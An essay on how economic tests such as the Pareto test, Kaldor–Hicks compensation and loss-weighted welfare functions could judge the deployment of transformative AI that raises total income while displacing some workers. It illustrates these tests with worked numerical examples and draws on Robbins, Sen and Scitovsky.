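# Pareto Improvement and Aggregate Welfare as Tests for Deploying Transformative AI

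## Ways to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others

A company deciding whether to release a powerful AI system, or a government deciding whether to license one, may find that the release would raise the country's total income but lower some people's wages. Economists and philosophers have debated such tradeoffs for more than a century, mostly in trade and taxation, and have proposed several tests for whether a change is worth making. The tests differ on how much the losses should count and on whether the winners could, or must, compensate the losers.

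The stakes are highest with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Deployment means putting a trained system to use, whether a company sells access to the public or an agency runs the system for its own work. Deploying a program that drafts letters might leave a few people with fewer hours of work, while deploying one that could do most office jobs might change what whole occupations earn.

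An invented example shows the difficulty. A country has three groups of equal size, and everyone within a group has the same income. The figures are per person, in thousands of dollars.

| Group | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and AI engineers | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| Other workers | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Workers the AI replaces | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Total, one person from each group | 300 | 356 | +56 |

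The total rises by 56, or nearly a fifth, while the replaced workers, who were already the poorest, lose 10, a quarter of what they had. Governments follow national income closely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that a rise in national income reflects a rise in social welfare only under stringent assumptions, most notably that the distribution of income was already the best one for society.

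### What "better off" means

Income stands in here for well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Evaluating outcomes* counts people as better off when they prefer their new situation, even if they don't have more money. A replaced worker who is glad to stop working night shifts might be better off with an income of 30 than with 40. Economists usually call the number that records a person's well-being "utility", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this number can represent quite different things, including satisfaction, resources and opportunities. To avoid these complications, the three-group example assumes that everyone prefers more income to less and that nothing else in their lives changes.

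A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no further Pareto improvement is possible from it. CORE Econ illustrates the difference with a game in which two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a harmless method of pest control and a toxic pesticide. If both use the pesticide, each gets a payoff of 2. If both use the harmless method, each gets 3. If only one uses the pesticide, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1.

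Moving Anil and Bala from 2 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement. The outcome where Anil gets 4 and Bala gets 1 is Pareto efficient, because every alternative is worse for Anil, but moving there from 2 each is not a Pareto improvement, because Bala loses. So a country can go from an inefficient outcome to an efficient one and leave some people worse off. Someone who argues for releasing an AI system because the result would be efficient has not shown that nobody loses or that the result is fair. For example, an allocation of food in which some people starve is Pareto efficient as long as someone enjoys each bit of the food.

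Economists often rank outcomes that have both winners and losers by using a social welfare function, which combines everyone's well-being into a single score for each outcome. The function is W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where Uᵢ(x) is person i's well-being in outcome x and n is the number of people. It can be a plain sum, or it can give more weight to some people's gains than to others'.

### Four tests

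A change passes the Pareto test if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. It passes the utilitarian test if total well-being rises. It passes the prioritarian test if a weighted total of well-being rises, with benefits counting for more the worse off the recipient is.

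These tests give different results for the three groups. Because the replaced workers lose, the release fails the Pareto test no matter how much the owners gain. Under the Kaldor–Hicks, utilitarian and prioritarian tests, a large enough gain can outweigh a loss. How large it must be differs from test to test, and for the utilitarian and prioritarian tests it depends on how much ten thousand dollars matters to a person who has forty thousand, which the table doesn't show.

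### The Pareto principle and the Pareto requirement

People often confuse two rules named after Pareto. Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone is better off in it. This is a sufficient condition for calling an outcome better. The Pareto requirement is a necessary condition for being allowed to act, since it permits a change only if no one loses.

Nearly every theory accepts the principle. Utilitarians accept it because raising each person's well-being raises the sum, and prioritarians can say the same of their weighted sum. Kenneth Arrow included it in a short list of modest-looking conditions and showed in 1951 that no general method of combining people's preferences into one ranking can meet them all. *Pareto Concepts*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides on public policy, calls a Pareto improvement unambiguously good from any reasonable "welfarist"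 perspective, meaning one that judges policies by people's well-being alone. But the slides add that sensible people who also value other things might reject a policy that raises everyone's well-being. For example, someone who thinks a release would break a solemn promise could oppose it even if it made everyone better off.

The principle applies to very few cases, though. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, illustrates it with a group that has shared out a basket of fruit. Under the principle, the group should keep making swaps that let some people enjoy their fruit more and no one enjoy theirs less, until none are left. It offers no guidance on whether to take a peach from one person and give it to another. Most policy changes hurt some group to benefit others, so the Pareto principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "remains generally silent".

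The principle therefore gives no verdict on the release in the table, whereas the requirement rules it out. The two are easy to confuse, but accepting the principle does not commit us to rejecting every change that is not a Pareto improvement. A prohibition needs a further argument, perhaps that it is wrong to impose losses on some people for other people's gain without their consent. That argument has force, but it gives every loser a veto. The University of Chicago slides take a middle position, that one might sometimes want policies that are not Pareto improvements but is then on "more tenuous normative grounds". "Tenuous" seems right if it means that fewer people will agree with the judgement, but not if it means that the judgement is probably false.

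### Why economists tried to avoid comparing people

*Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) traces how Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian who trained as an engineer before turning to economics, arrived at the definition that made him famous. Pareto was a passionate free-trader who wanted to prove that free competition makes a society as well off as it can be. In 1894 he tried to prove this by expressing each person's satisfaction as a quantity of one common good (if a kilo of meat trades for two kilos of wheat, it counts as two kilos of wheat) and adding up the quantities. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions can't be added because they are different in kind.

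Pareto reworked the proof by asking who would gain and who would lose from a small change. He pointed out that the gainers could compensate the losers as long as the gains, measured in goods, exceeded the losses. In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), he defined the social maximum as a position from which any small move benefits some people and harms others. He also found that pure economics could not establish whether free competition or collectivism was the better way to reach such a position, a conclusion that fit poorly with his politics.

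Pareto later allowed comparisons between people. Writing as a sociologist in 1913, he imagined a government that collects people's assessments of one another's gains and losses, gives those assessments different weights (low for criminals, high for their victims) and adds them up. According to Mornati, Pareto deliberately retreated from the view he held in economics because people and governments do make such comparisons.

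British economists were meanwhile freely comparing different people's satisfaction, and a popular argument for taxing the rich depended on such comparisons. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, set the argument out step by step to show where it fails. The argument starts from the premise that the more a person has of anything, including income, the less they value a little more of it. An extra pound is therefore worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a transfer from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided that it does not much reduce production.

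Robbins accepted the starting point, which concerns how one person ranks alternatives, but rejected extending it to comparisons between people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking will not settle it, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and introspection does not help because neither can look into the other's mind. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", Robbins concluded. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior one, we might find the claim hateful, but we could not show that it was wrong "in any objective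 sense".

Most readers of the three-group table will probably think that losing 10 out of 40 must hurt more than gaining 10 on top of 200 helps. Thinking this means comparing different people's satisfaction, as Western democracies do when they assume, for many purposes, that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. Robbins allowed that they could defend this assumption as convenient, or by appeal to ultimate standards of obligation, but not as science. He also argued that even a proof that a policy raises total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

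Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* documents a largely hostile reaction to Robbins. Roy Harrod complained in 1938 that on Robbins's terms the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified". Lindley Fraser thought Robbins was asking for too much certainty, since all social relations are full of doubts of this sort. Terence Hutchison argued that economists could define comparisons of utility between people scientifically, by testing how people react to stimuli. Robbins answered Harrod in a short comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), where he began by promising to show "how very slender the practical implications" of their differences were. In his view, economists could give all the advice they liked, so long as they did not present it as a finding of economic science.

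Even so, most economists came to accept his position, according to the essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which defends such comparisons. Some looked for a test that would avoid comparisons but still apply when a change left some people worse off, and in 1939 Kaldor and Hicks proposed asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson instead kept the social welfare function but wanted to build it only from each person's own ranking of outcomes, using principles of fairness to connect one person's ranking to another's. They never specified those principles. In 1970 Amartya Sen widened the framework to allow explicit comparisons of well-being, which was essentially a return to the older welfare economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

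Robbins's argument is strong against an economist who claims scientific authority for a sum of satisfactions. It has much less force against a minister or a company board deciding whether to release an AI system, because they have to make a value judgement whatever they do. Refusing every change that has a loser is also a value judgement. So the fact that the utilitarian and prioritarian tests rest on comparisons between people is not by itself a reason to prefer the Pareto requirement. But people who use those tests still have to say what their comparisons are and why anyone should accept them.

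### Where the tests apply

The obvious place to apply a test is the decision to release a system. A developer or regulator compares the future with the system to the future without it and asks whether the change passes. The people who make this decision usually do so at an identifiable moment, and they can attach conditions, such as a lower price, a delay, or payments to workers who lose out.

Developers can also apply a test earlier, by building it into the alignment target, which is whatever they train an AI system to serve, such as an aggregate of many people's preferences. Suppose a city lets an AI system redraw its bus routes every month. Almost any new map leaves someone with a longer walk. If the target is the sum of passengers' well-being, the system will cut a quiet route whenever other passengers gain more than the route's few users lose. If the target includes the Pareto requirement,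 the system can cut the route only when it fully compensates each of those users. The city settles most of these choices when it accepts the target, and it may never review them one by one, as a regulator would review a release.

Robbins's problem of comparing one person's gains with another's losses is also harder to put off when training AI systems. A minister can say that the replaced workers' loss matters more than the owners' gain without giving a method for comparing them, but developers who want to train a system on many people's preferences need a procedure for combining them. If they put everyone's preferences on a common scale, the scale determines how much each person's gains and losses count. If they instead count preferences like votes, a person who would lose a livelihood has the same say as one who would save a few minutes.

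## The Pareto test: no one may be made worse off

The release in the three-group example fails the Pareto test because the replaced workers fall from 40 to 30. It would pass if each owner paid one replaced worker 12, which would leave the groups at 248, 66 and 42. The test therefore allows automation only if the losers actually receive enough to make up for their losses.

Few large economic changes have met the Pareto standard. Its defenders argue that it avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, that it comes close to requiring everyone's consent, and that it stops people from using others merely as a means to their own gains.

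### Avoiding comparisons between people

The test only requires knowing whether each person is better or worse off. Nobody has to judge whether 10 matters more to a replaced worker than 60 does to an owner, so the test avoids Robbins's objection.

But the objection doesn't justify forbidding the release, which the Pareto test would do. If we can't compare the owners' gain with the workers' loss, we can't tell whether the release does more good than harm.

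The difficulty of comparing satisfactions is not enough to justify a ban on making anyone worse off, since such a ban lets the smallest loss block the largest gain. Suppose a diagnostic system would save a thousand lives and cost one consultant a day's fees. The test rules it out unless someone compensates the consultant. A defender could reply that the ban does not weigh gains against losses. It limits what we may do to people, much as a rule against theft applies even if the thief would greatly enjoy the money. That view is coherent, but it rests on the claim that imposing a loss wrongs the loser, not on the difficulty of comparing satisfactions.

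The comparisons are also needed to choose between changes that pass the test. If each owner paid a replaced worker 50 instead of 12, the groups would end up at 210, 66 and 80, and everyone would still be better off than before the release. The test permits both payments and gives no reason to choose between them, although the larger one leaves an owner with 38 less and a replaced worker with 38 more.

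### Unanimous consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked in 1896 when a parliament may tax people. According to *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026), he regarded taxation as coercion, legitimate only under rules that free individuals could accept. He thought it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for something that does not further their interests (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017). He proposed requiring unanimity, because people who can block a tax will not agree to one that costs them more than they get from it. He later settled for a majority of three quarters or seven eighths, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*.

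The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock extended the idea from taxes to collective decisions in general in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962; the relevant chapter is on Econlib as *The Rule of Unanimity*). They argued that a majority imposes costs on the minority in the same way that a factory's smoke imposes costs on its neighbours, a problem economists had long studied, and that only a rule of unanimity protects everyone from such costs. Unanimity need not prevent action, because the people who gain can compensate the others with whatever payment secures their agreement. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to prevent, the residents could pay a tax that subsidises the factory's new equipment, and both sides would vote for the plan.

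If a regulator offers the replaced workers a payment and they refuse it, that doesn't show the payment would leave them worse off. A worker who loses 10 might refuse 12 in the hope of getting more. The other two groups gain 66 for every replaced worker, so anyone who can block the release can hold out for most of that sum. If a million workers each have a veto, each can demand a share of everyone's gains, and their demands could easily add up to more than the total gains.

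People also agree to things that may harm them. Kobus, Kurek and Parker (2025), in *Ranking Policies Under Loss Aversion and Inequality Aversion*, describe Eyal's argument that the maxim "first, do no harm" led American and European policy makers to refuse trials that would have deliberately exposed volunteers to Covid-19. A rule based on consent would have allowed those trials, while a rule against leaving anyone worse off might not. (Whether people can consent to a risk on everyone's behalf is a separate problem, which arises with catastrophic risk.)

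Bargaining also takes a lot of time and effort. Government would do very little if it needed everyone's agreement, according to Essential Scholars' (2023) guide to Buchanan's thought. Buchanan and Tullock accept this, observing in Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if the time and effort of reaching decisions were all that mattered.

Their answer is to require unanimity on the rules rather than on each decision. People choosing a voting rule don't know which future votes they will lose. Each can compare their expected losses from those votes with the burden of bargaining until everyone agreed every time. If bargaining would be the greater burden, each has a selfish reason to accept majority rule, and nobody has to compare their own satisfaction with anyone else's. A country might agree in the same way to let a regulator license systems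 that hurt some workers, perhaps with generous unemployment insurance for whoever turns out to lose.

That argument works well for a long series of modest changes that hurt different people each time. It works less well for transformative AI, which might bring one very large change, and people in different jobs, such as translators and plumbers, already have some idea which of them it would hurt first. Buchanan and Tullock concede in a footnote that sharp differences between people could prevent agreement even on the rules.

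Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, where any group that agrees on something may go ahead, from collective unanimity, where the whole political community must authorise it. A developer and its customers achieve individual unanimity by signing a contract, but the workers the system replaces have no say in it. The Pareto test is closer to collective unanimity because it counts everyone the release affects.

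But refusing a release affects people too. If one worker blocks a system that would have cured some patients, those patients are subject to a decision they never agreed to. Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable in politics, and that a universal right of consent is therefore impossible. Making bargaining easier would not fully solve this problem, because the patients would still have to buy the worker's permission.

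### Using people for other people's benefit

The remaining defence is moral. A replaced worker who loses 10 gets nothing from the country's total rising by 56. If the country goes ahead anyway, it seems to treat that worker merely as a means to the owners' gains. Many people, following Immanuel Kant, think this is always wrong.

However, most people who lose from a new technology are not used as a means to anyone's gain. When a better bakery opens across the street, the old baker loses customers, but the new baker does not use the old one and would do just as well if the old baker's shop had been empty. Most job losses from AI are like this. The owners of an AI system gain because it does the work cheaply, and they would gain just as much if every worker it replaced found a better job the next day. A rule against using people would therefore allow the new bakery, though it would forbid seizing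 someone's land for a railway without paying for it.

The defence is stronger where the developer trained the system on the workers' own writing, drawings or code without paying them for that use. The owners then profit partly from that work, so the workers have a claim to payment that the old baker lacks. But this claim does not depend on whether they end up worse off. An illustrator whose income rose would also have it, while someone whose work was never in the training data would not.

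### Protecting those who are already ahead

The Pareto test protects people from losing what they have, however they got it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The test, applied strictly and starting from the world as it was, would have required paying the owners.

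A less shocking but more common case would be an AI system that gives poor tenants good legal advice for almost nothing and reduces lawyers' incomes from 200 to 190. The test treats the lawyers' loss of 10 the same as the replaced workers' loss of 10, although the workers started with a fifth as much. Thomas quotes a line from Wicksell's essay, "there can be justice only among equals", and a veto is worth most to people who already have a lot to defend.

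One reply is that a country can redistribute separately. It can tax lawyers because they are rich, without requiring them to bear losses from every new technology. But a new tax also makes some people worse off, so this reply works only if taxation is exempt from the test. Another reply is that a rule protecting everyone is harder to evade than one protecting only the deserving, since officials would decide who deserves protection and might well listen to lawyers more than to tenants. This reply has some force in countries where poor people have little political influence. But it shows only that protecting the lawyers might be necessary to protect anyone, not that they have a right to their 200.

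### Worse off than what?

Whether a release leaves someone worse off depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with. Suppose a rival would otherwise release a similar system and leave the replaced group at 28. Suppose also that the workers are entitled to 5 on top of their present income because the system was trained on their data.

| Baseline | Replaced group's income at the baseline | Change if the release leaves them at 30 |
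|---|---|---|
| Today's position | 40 | −10 |
| What would happen without this release | 28 | +2 |
| What the group is entitled to | 45 | −15 |

If the other two groups would also do no better under the rival, the release becomes a Pareto improvement over what would otherwise happen, even though the system is the same and the workers still end up with 30.

Today's position is the easiest baseline to observe, but using it attributes to the release changes that were coming anyway. If the workers' employer was about to close, the release did not cause all of their fall from 40 to 30. Comparing the release with what would happen without it isolates the release's effects. But this requires a forecast, and the developer is often in the best position to make it and has the most to gain from predicting that people would fare badly without the release.

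The forecast can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose two developers have equivalent systems, and the replaced workers will fall from 40 to 30 if either or both are released. Each developer expects the other to go ahead, so each can truthfully say that its own release makes the workers no worse off, since they would be at 30 anyway. Both releases pass the test, but together they leave every replaced worker 10 worse off. By the same reasoning, if there were ten such developers, all ten releases would pass.

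The baseline should depend on what the decision-maker controls. A government that licenses every developer can stop all of them, so it should compare the releases with a world in which none goes ahead. A single company can't stop its rival, so it can take the rival's plans into account. But it should have to show that the rival would release a similar system, that the rival is not going ahead only because it expects the company to, and that the two could not agree to wait or to compensate the workers together.

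Timing also matters. If the rival is a year behind, the workers lose 10 in the first year, because they would otherwise still have earned 40, and gain 2 in each later year. Ignoring interest, they need five more years to break even. A company that says "someone else would do it" may therefore be right about the long run and still leave workers worse off for several years.

Under the entitlement baseline, the slave owners lost nothing that counts, because they were never entitled to own people. This baseline could also resolve the case of the two developers, if workers have a right to some minimum regardless of who releases the system. But people disagree about entitlements. The company's owners will say that wages already paid for the workers' data, and the workers will say that nobody mentioned training an AI when they took the job. The entitlement baseline therefore removes one of the Pareto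 test's main attractions, which is that it avoids contested value judgements.

Ordinary people's judgements shift with the baseline too. Freund and Özden, in *Trade Policy and Loss Aversion*, asked 303 visitors to the Washington Mall in June 2004 about a tariff that would raise the price of a good from $30 to $40. Each person answered one of three versions. 60% supported the tariff when it would prevent a 10% pay cut and $20 million in losses, but 37% did when it would bring a 10% pay rise and $20 million in extra profit. When the tariff already existed and removing it would cost the industry the same amounts, 61% wanted to keep it.

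Visitors to the Mall are not a representative sample, but the gap is large. The gap also suggests that a developer could benefit from releasing a system first and arguing for it later, because the release changes what people regard as normal. After a few months, withdrawing the system would count as a loss to its users.

### Groups and the people in them

Regulators seldom know what will happen to each person, so they are more likely to ask whether any group is worse off. But a group can gain on average while some of its members lose. If nine workers gain 10 each and a tenth loses 30, the average gain is 6, and a regulator looking at that average would conclude that the group had gained.

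Splitting the ten into two teams of five does not reveal the loss. The tenth worker's team still gains 2 on average, because its four winners together gain 40 and its loser loses 30. In a group of four, the gains and the loss cancel out. The average is negative only in a group of three or fewer. A smaller loss requires a smaller group to detect, so a loss of 15 would show up only in a group of one or two.

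The condition "no group is worse off" is the same as the Pareto test when each group contains one person, but requires only that average income not fall when the whole country is one group. Whoever defines the groups can therefore get almost any rule between these two. The same problem arises when developers write a minimum for each group into a system's training objective.

A policy that helps people on average can still make some of them worse off. In the 1990s, Connecticut replaced a welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, with Jobs First, which paid more generously but had a strict time limit. Evaluators randomly assigned households to one of the two programmes. As Kobus and colleagues recount, earlier researchers found that Jobs First had a positive average effect but left some better off and others worse off.

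No single group size is right, but some groupings are better than others. Regulators should fix the groups before they know the results, so that nobody can merge a losing occupation with a winning one. They should also group people by how the system causes them losses, which would separate medical transcribers from nurses even if a hospital employs both. An average means more when the group's members share their gains, as in a family or a union with a common fund. If the nine winners in the example pay the tenth person a total of 30, nobody is worse off, and the average no longer hides a loss. Without such sharing, a regulator could report the number of losers and the size of their losses alongside each average.

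### What counts as a loss

The three-group example counts only income, but a replaced worker whose lost income is fully compensated may still miss the job. This would be a loss under CORE Econ's definition, by which people are worse off if they prefer their old situation. The payment would then also have to make up for losing the work itself, and for someone who built a life around that work, there might be no feasible sum large enough.

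Status poses an even harder problem. The other workers in the example gain 6, but their income falls from 30% of an owner's to about 25%. If people care about their position relative to others, many of the apparent winners could claim to be worse off. One person can move up in rank only if someone else moves down, so a test that counted every fall in rank as a loss would forbid any change to the order, even one that at least doubled everyone's income.

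Political power is also relative, but the reason to count it is stronger because it does not depend on envy. If owners use their extra 60 to influence elections, the other workers may later lose things that matter to them. A cash payment today would not protect them from that, so a release may pass a test that counts only current income even though it makes later losses more likely.

Some people would also dislike what others gain. A novelist who loses readers to AI-written books is worse off by almost any definition. A reader who keeps every favourite author but hates that other people enjoy AI-written books also has a preference against the release. If that preference counts, anyone who minds what other people read, watch or use can block the release.

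### Sen's Paretian liberal

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that such preferences create a problem even for the Pareto principle, the modest rule that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. No method of ranking outcomes that works for all possible preferences can satisfy both this principle and a very weak condition of liberty. The liberty condition is that at least two people each have at least one choice, such as whether to sleep on their back or their side, where their own preference determines which outcome society ranks higher.

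Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude could read it, Lewd could read it, or it could go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
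| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Under the liberty principle, Lewd decides whether to read the book and would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude also decides whether to read it and would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle it must rank higher. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

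The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that people should be able to trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would prefer that outcome to Lewd reading it. This restores the Pareto principle, though someone would have to check that Prude kept the promise. Julian Blau proved that the conflict arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about each other's choices. If we count only what each wants for themselves, Prude is content not to read, Lewd is content to read, and the circle disappears.

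Sen suggested that liberty might ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's choices, but also that those who value liberty may have to give up the Pareto principle in some cases. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, found that a version of the problem also affects Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom.

This case is a bigger problem for the Pareto test than for the Pareto principle. If nobody is reading the book, letting Lewd read it makes Prude worse off by Prude's own ranking, so the test would forbid it. The obvious remedy is to ignore preferences about other people's private choices, which need not mean abandoning Pareto's ideas. In *Pareto Versus Welfare*, Hockett disputes the claim that the Pareto principle requires us to judge outcomes by preferences alone. But someone then has to decide which preferences concern a person's own life,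 and some cases are unclear. For example, an illustrator who keeps every client, but whose skill people no longer admire, has lost something that only other people's attitudes could provide.

### Corden's softer rule

A government can give weight to losses without ruling them all out. In 1974 the economist Max Corden called this approach a "conservative social welfare function" and used it to explain why governments protect declining industries from imports. Such a government tries to prevent "significant absolute reductions in real incomes" (quoted in Freund and Özden) for any sizeable part of the population. Small losses and losses to very small groups count for little. Relative losses don't count at all, so the other workers in the example would have no grounds to complain that the owners had pulled further ahead.

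Open Borders' *The conservative social welfare function* gives a simple version:

V = f(ΔU₁) + f(ΔU₂) + … + f(ΔUₙ)

Here ΔUᵢ is the change in person i's well-being, and f turns each change into a score. The score is zero if well-being doesn't change, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and a loss subtracts much more than an equal gain adds.

Suppose we measure well-being by income and count each unit lost double. The release scores 60 + 6 − 20 = 46 and passes. If every unit lost had the same weight, the release would fail only if that weight were more than 6.6 times the weight of a unit gained. To give large losses extra weight, suppose instead that the first 5 units a person loses count double and any further units count tenfold. The replaced workers' loss of 10 then counts as 60, and the release barely passes, with a score of 6. If they had lost 12, their loss would have counted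 as 80 and the release would have failed.

Partial compensation helps under this rule. If each owner paid a replaced worker 5, the score would rise from 6 to 51, but the Pareto verdict would not change. Corden's approach therefore gives a developer that can afford to make up only part of the losses a reason to pay what it can. Many developers may be in this position. A commenter on the online essay *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* points out that a single AI company in a competitive market can't compensate everyone it displaces without falling behind rivals that pay nothing.

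Freund and Özden call Corden's function ad hoc because he chose it to match existing government policies rather than deriving it from what people want. They base it on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Kobus and colleagues cite a survey in eight European countries and a meta-analysis of 150 studies, both of which suggest that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If losing 10 makes a person's life worse by more than gaining 10 would improve it, the extra weight on losses reflects their well-being. But if the pain fades in a few months, the case for a large permanent penalty is much weaker.

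Counting losses separately can change how a real policy ranks. Kobus and colleagues reanalysed the Connecticut data using six criteria. All six took account of changes in income, and most also took account of final incomes. Jobs First had a better average than the programme it replaced, but the data did not support ranking it higher under any of the criteria, and never ruled out the opposite ranking. The advantage of Jobs First came mainly from large gains among higher-income households, while the older programme carried a lower risk of small losses.

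Corden's rule shares some of the Pareto test's problems. It needs a baseline, and because f depends only on the size of a change, a lawyer's fall from 200 to 190 counts as much as a worker's fall from 40 to 30. Open Borders suggests that rules of this kind may keep farm subsidies and other handouts to interest groups alive. A government could reduce the problem by giving extra weight to losses among the poor, but it would then be comparing people's welfare more openly.

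Another approach limits how much one person may lose for another's benefit. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) start with two people, Ana and Ben, who have the same income, and ask how much Ana may lose if Ben's income can rise without limit. They consider rules that give each person's income y a score f(y) and add up the scores. In one common family of rules, f(y) = y^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of y when η is 1, and a higher η means a stronger aversion to inequality. If η is 1 or less, Ana may lose everything. If η is 2, each person's score is −1/y. If both start with 40, their scores add up to −1/20. Ben's score stays below zero however rich he becomes, so Ana must keep at least 20 for the total not to fall.

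With η at 3, she would keep about 28. But these limits weaken as the number of winners grows. With η at 2, Ana is sure of only a third of her income if two people gain without limit, and only a tenth if nine do. In a country with millions of potential winners, this kind of sum guarantees her almost nothing, so a government that wants no one to fall below a certain level has to set that floor as a separate condition.

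## The Kaldor–Hicks test: could the winners pay the losers?

Britain's Corn Laws taxed imported grain until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Repeal helped everyone who bought bread and hurt the landowners whose grain the tax had protected. Economists had long supported repeal, but Harrod pointed out in 1938 that they could call the gain larger than the loss only by treating landowners and bread buyers as equal in some sense. Robbins had said that science could not justify this assumption.

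Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to compare people's satisfaction. They only had to show that the rest of the country could fully compensate the landowners and still be better off. In a passage quoted in Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he said that whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was "a political question" that economists, as economists, had no special authority to answer.

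John Hicks took up the idea the same year. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) pointed out that almost every reform fails the Pareto test because it changes some prices and so hurts either buyers or sellers. He also proposed a second version of the compensation test, which a change passes if the losers could not offer the winners a large enough bribe to give it up (HET Website, *The Paretian System*).

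In the three-group example, the winners gain 66 for every replaced worker who loses 10, so they could pay the 10 and have 56 left. The replaced workers could not pay the winners to give up the release, because each worker would offer at most 10 and the winners would want at least 66 for each of them. The release passes both versions of the test even if the winners pay nothing. It would still pass if the replaced workers lost their entire income of 40.

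### Putting a price on gains and losses

Real changes affect prices, working conditions and things nobody sells, as well as incomes. Economists convert these effects into money in two ways. The compensating variation is the sum that would return a person to their old level of well-being after the change. For a winner it is the most they could give up, and for a loser it is the least they would need to receive. The equivalent variation is the sum that would affect a person's well-being as much as the change itself. For a winner it is the least they would accept to go without the change, and for a loser it is the most they would pay to stop it.

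The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* (2018) uses the example of oranges whose price falls from six cents to four. A shopper's compensating variation is the most they would pay for a licence to buy at four cents. Their equivalent variation is the least they would accept to keep paying six.

The two sums can differ widely. Suppose a clinic plans to replace its doctors with an AI system. Rosa, a patient with an income of 30, considers any income with human doctors as good as an income 50% higher without them. After the switch she would need 45 to be as well off as before, so her compensating variation is 15. But she would pay at most 10 to prevent the switch, because 20 with human doctors is as good to her as 30 without.

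If the clinic's owner would gain 12, the switch fails Kaldor's version of the test, since the owner can't cover Rosa's 15. It passes Hicks's version, since Rosa can't outbid the owner's 12. The result depends on whether the owner has to buy out Rosa or Rosa has to buy out the owner, that is, on who has the right to decide. Feldman notes that when a change that benefits someone is reversed, that person can lose more than they gained, and says that this "should puzzle and disturb the reader".

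### When a change and its reversal both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a worse problem. Suppose Ann and Bob consume AI services and human services, such as lessons from a teacher. Both prefer one unit of each to two units of either.

| | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| State P | 2 units of human services | 1 unit of AI services |
| State Q | 1 unit of human services | 2 units of AI services |

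Moving from P to Q helps Bob and hurts Ann. But in Q, Bob could give Ann one of his AI units. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to the two human units she had in P. Bob would have one AI unit, as he did in P. If he kept a small part of the unit he gave her, both would be better off than in P, so Q passes the test against P.

Moving from Q back to P helps Ann and hurts Bob. But in P, Ann could give Bob one of her human units. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to the two AI units he had in Q, and she would have one human unit, as in Q. She could also give him slightly less than a full unit, leaving both of them better off than in Q. So P passes the test against Q. A regulator who followed the test would approve the AI services, then approve withdrawing them, and then approve them again.

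This can happen because Q has more AI services than P but fewer human ones, so neither state has more of everything to share. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that some lawyers and philosophers have used such reversals to question cost–benefit analysis in general.

Scitovsky proposed a double test. A change passes only if the winners could compensate the losers and no redistribution of the original goods could make everyone better off than the change would. This combines Kaldor's version with Hicks's. Moving from P to Q fails because Ann could give Bob a human unit in P, which would leave both of them better off than Q would. Moving from Q to P fails too, so the regulator can't use the double test to rank P and Q.

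Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the double test depends too much on how goods are currently distributed. It can approve one state and not another even when both contain the same goods, shared out differently. He wanted to compare everything people could achieve by redistributing the goods in each state. One state would count as better only if its possibilities were better throughout, a standard few real changes would meet.

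William Gorman showed in 1955 that approvals under the double test do not form a consistent ranking. HET Website describes a case with three options where G beats D and D beats F, but G does not beat F. The approvals can even go in a circle, as could happen if a government were choosing between three AI policies that each produced a different mix of goods.

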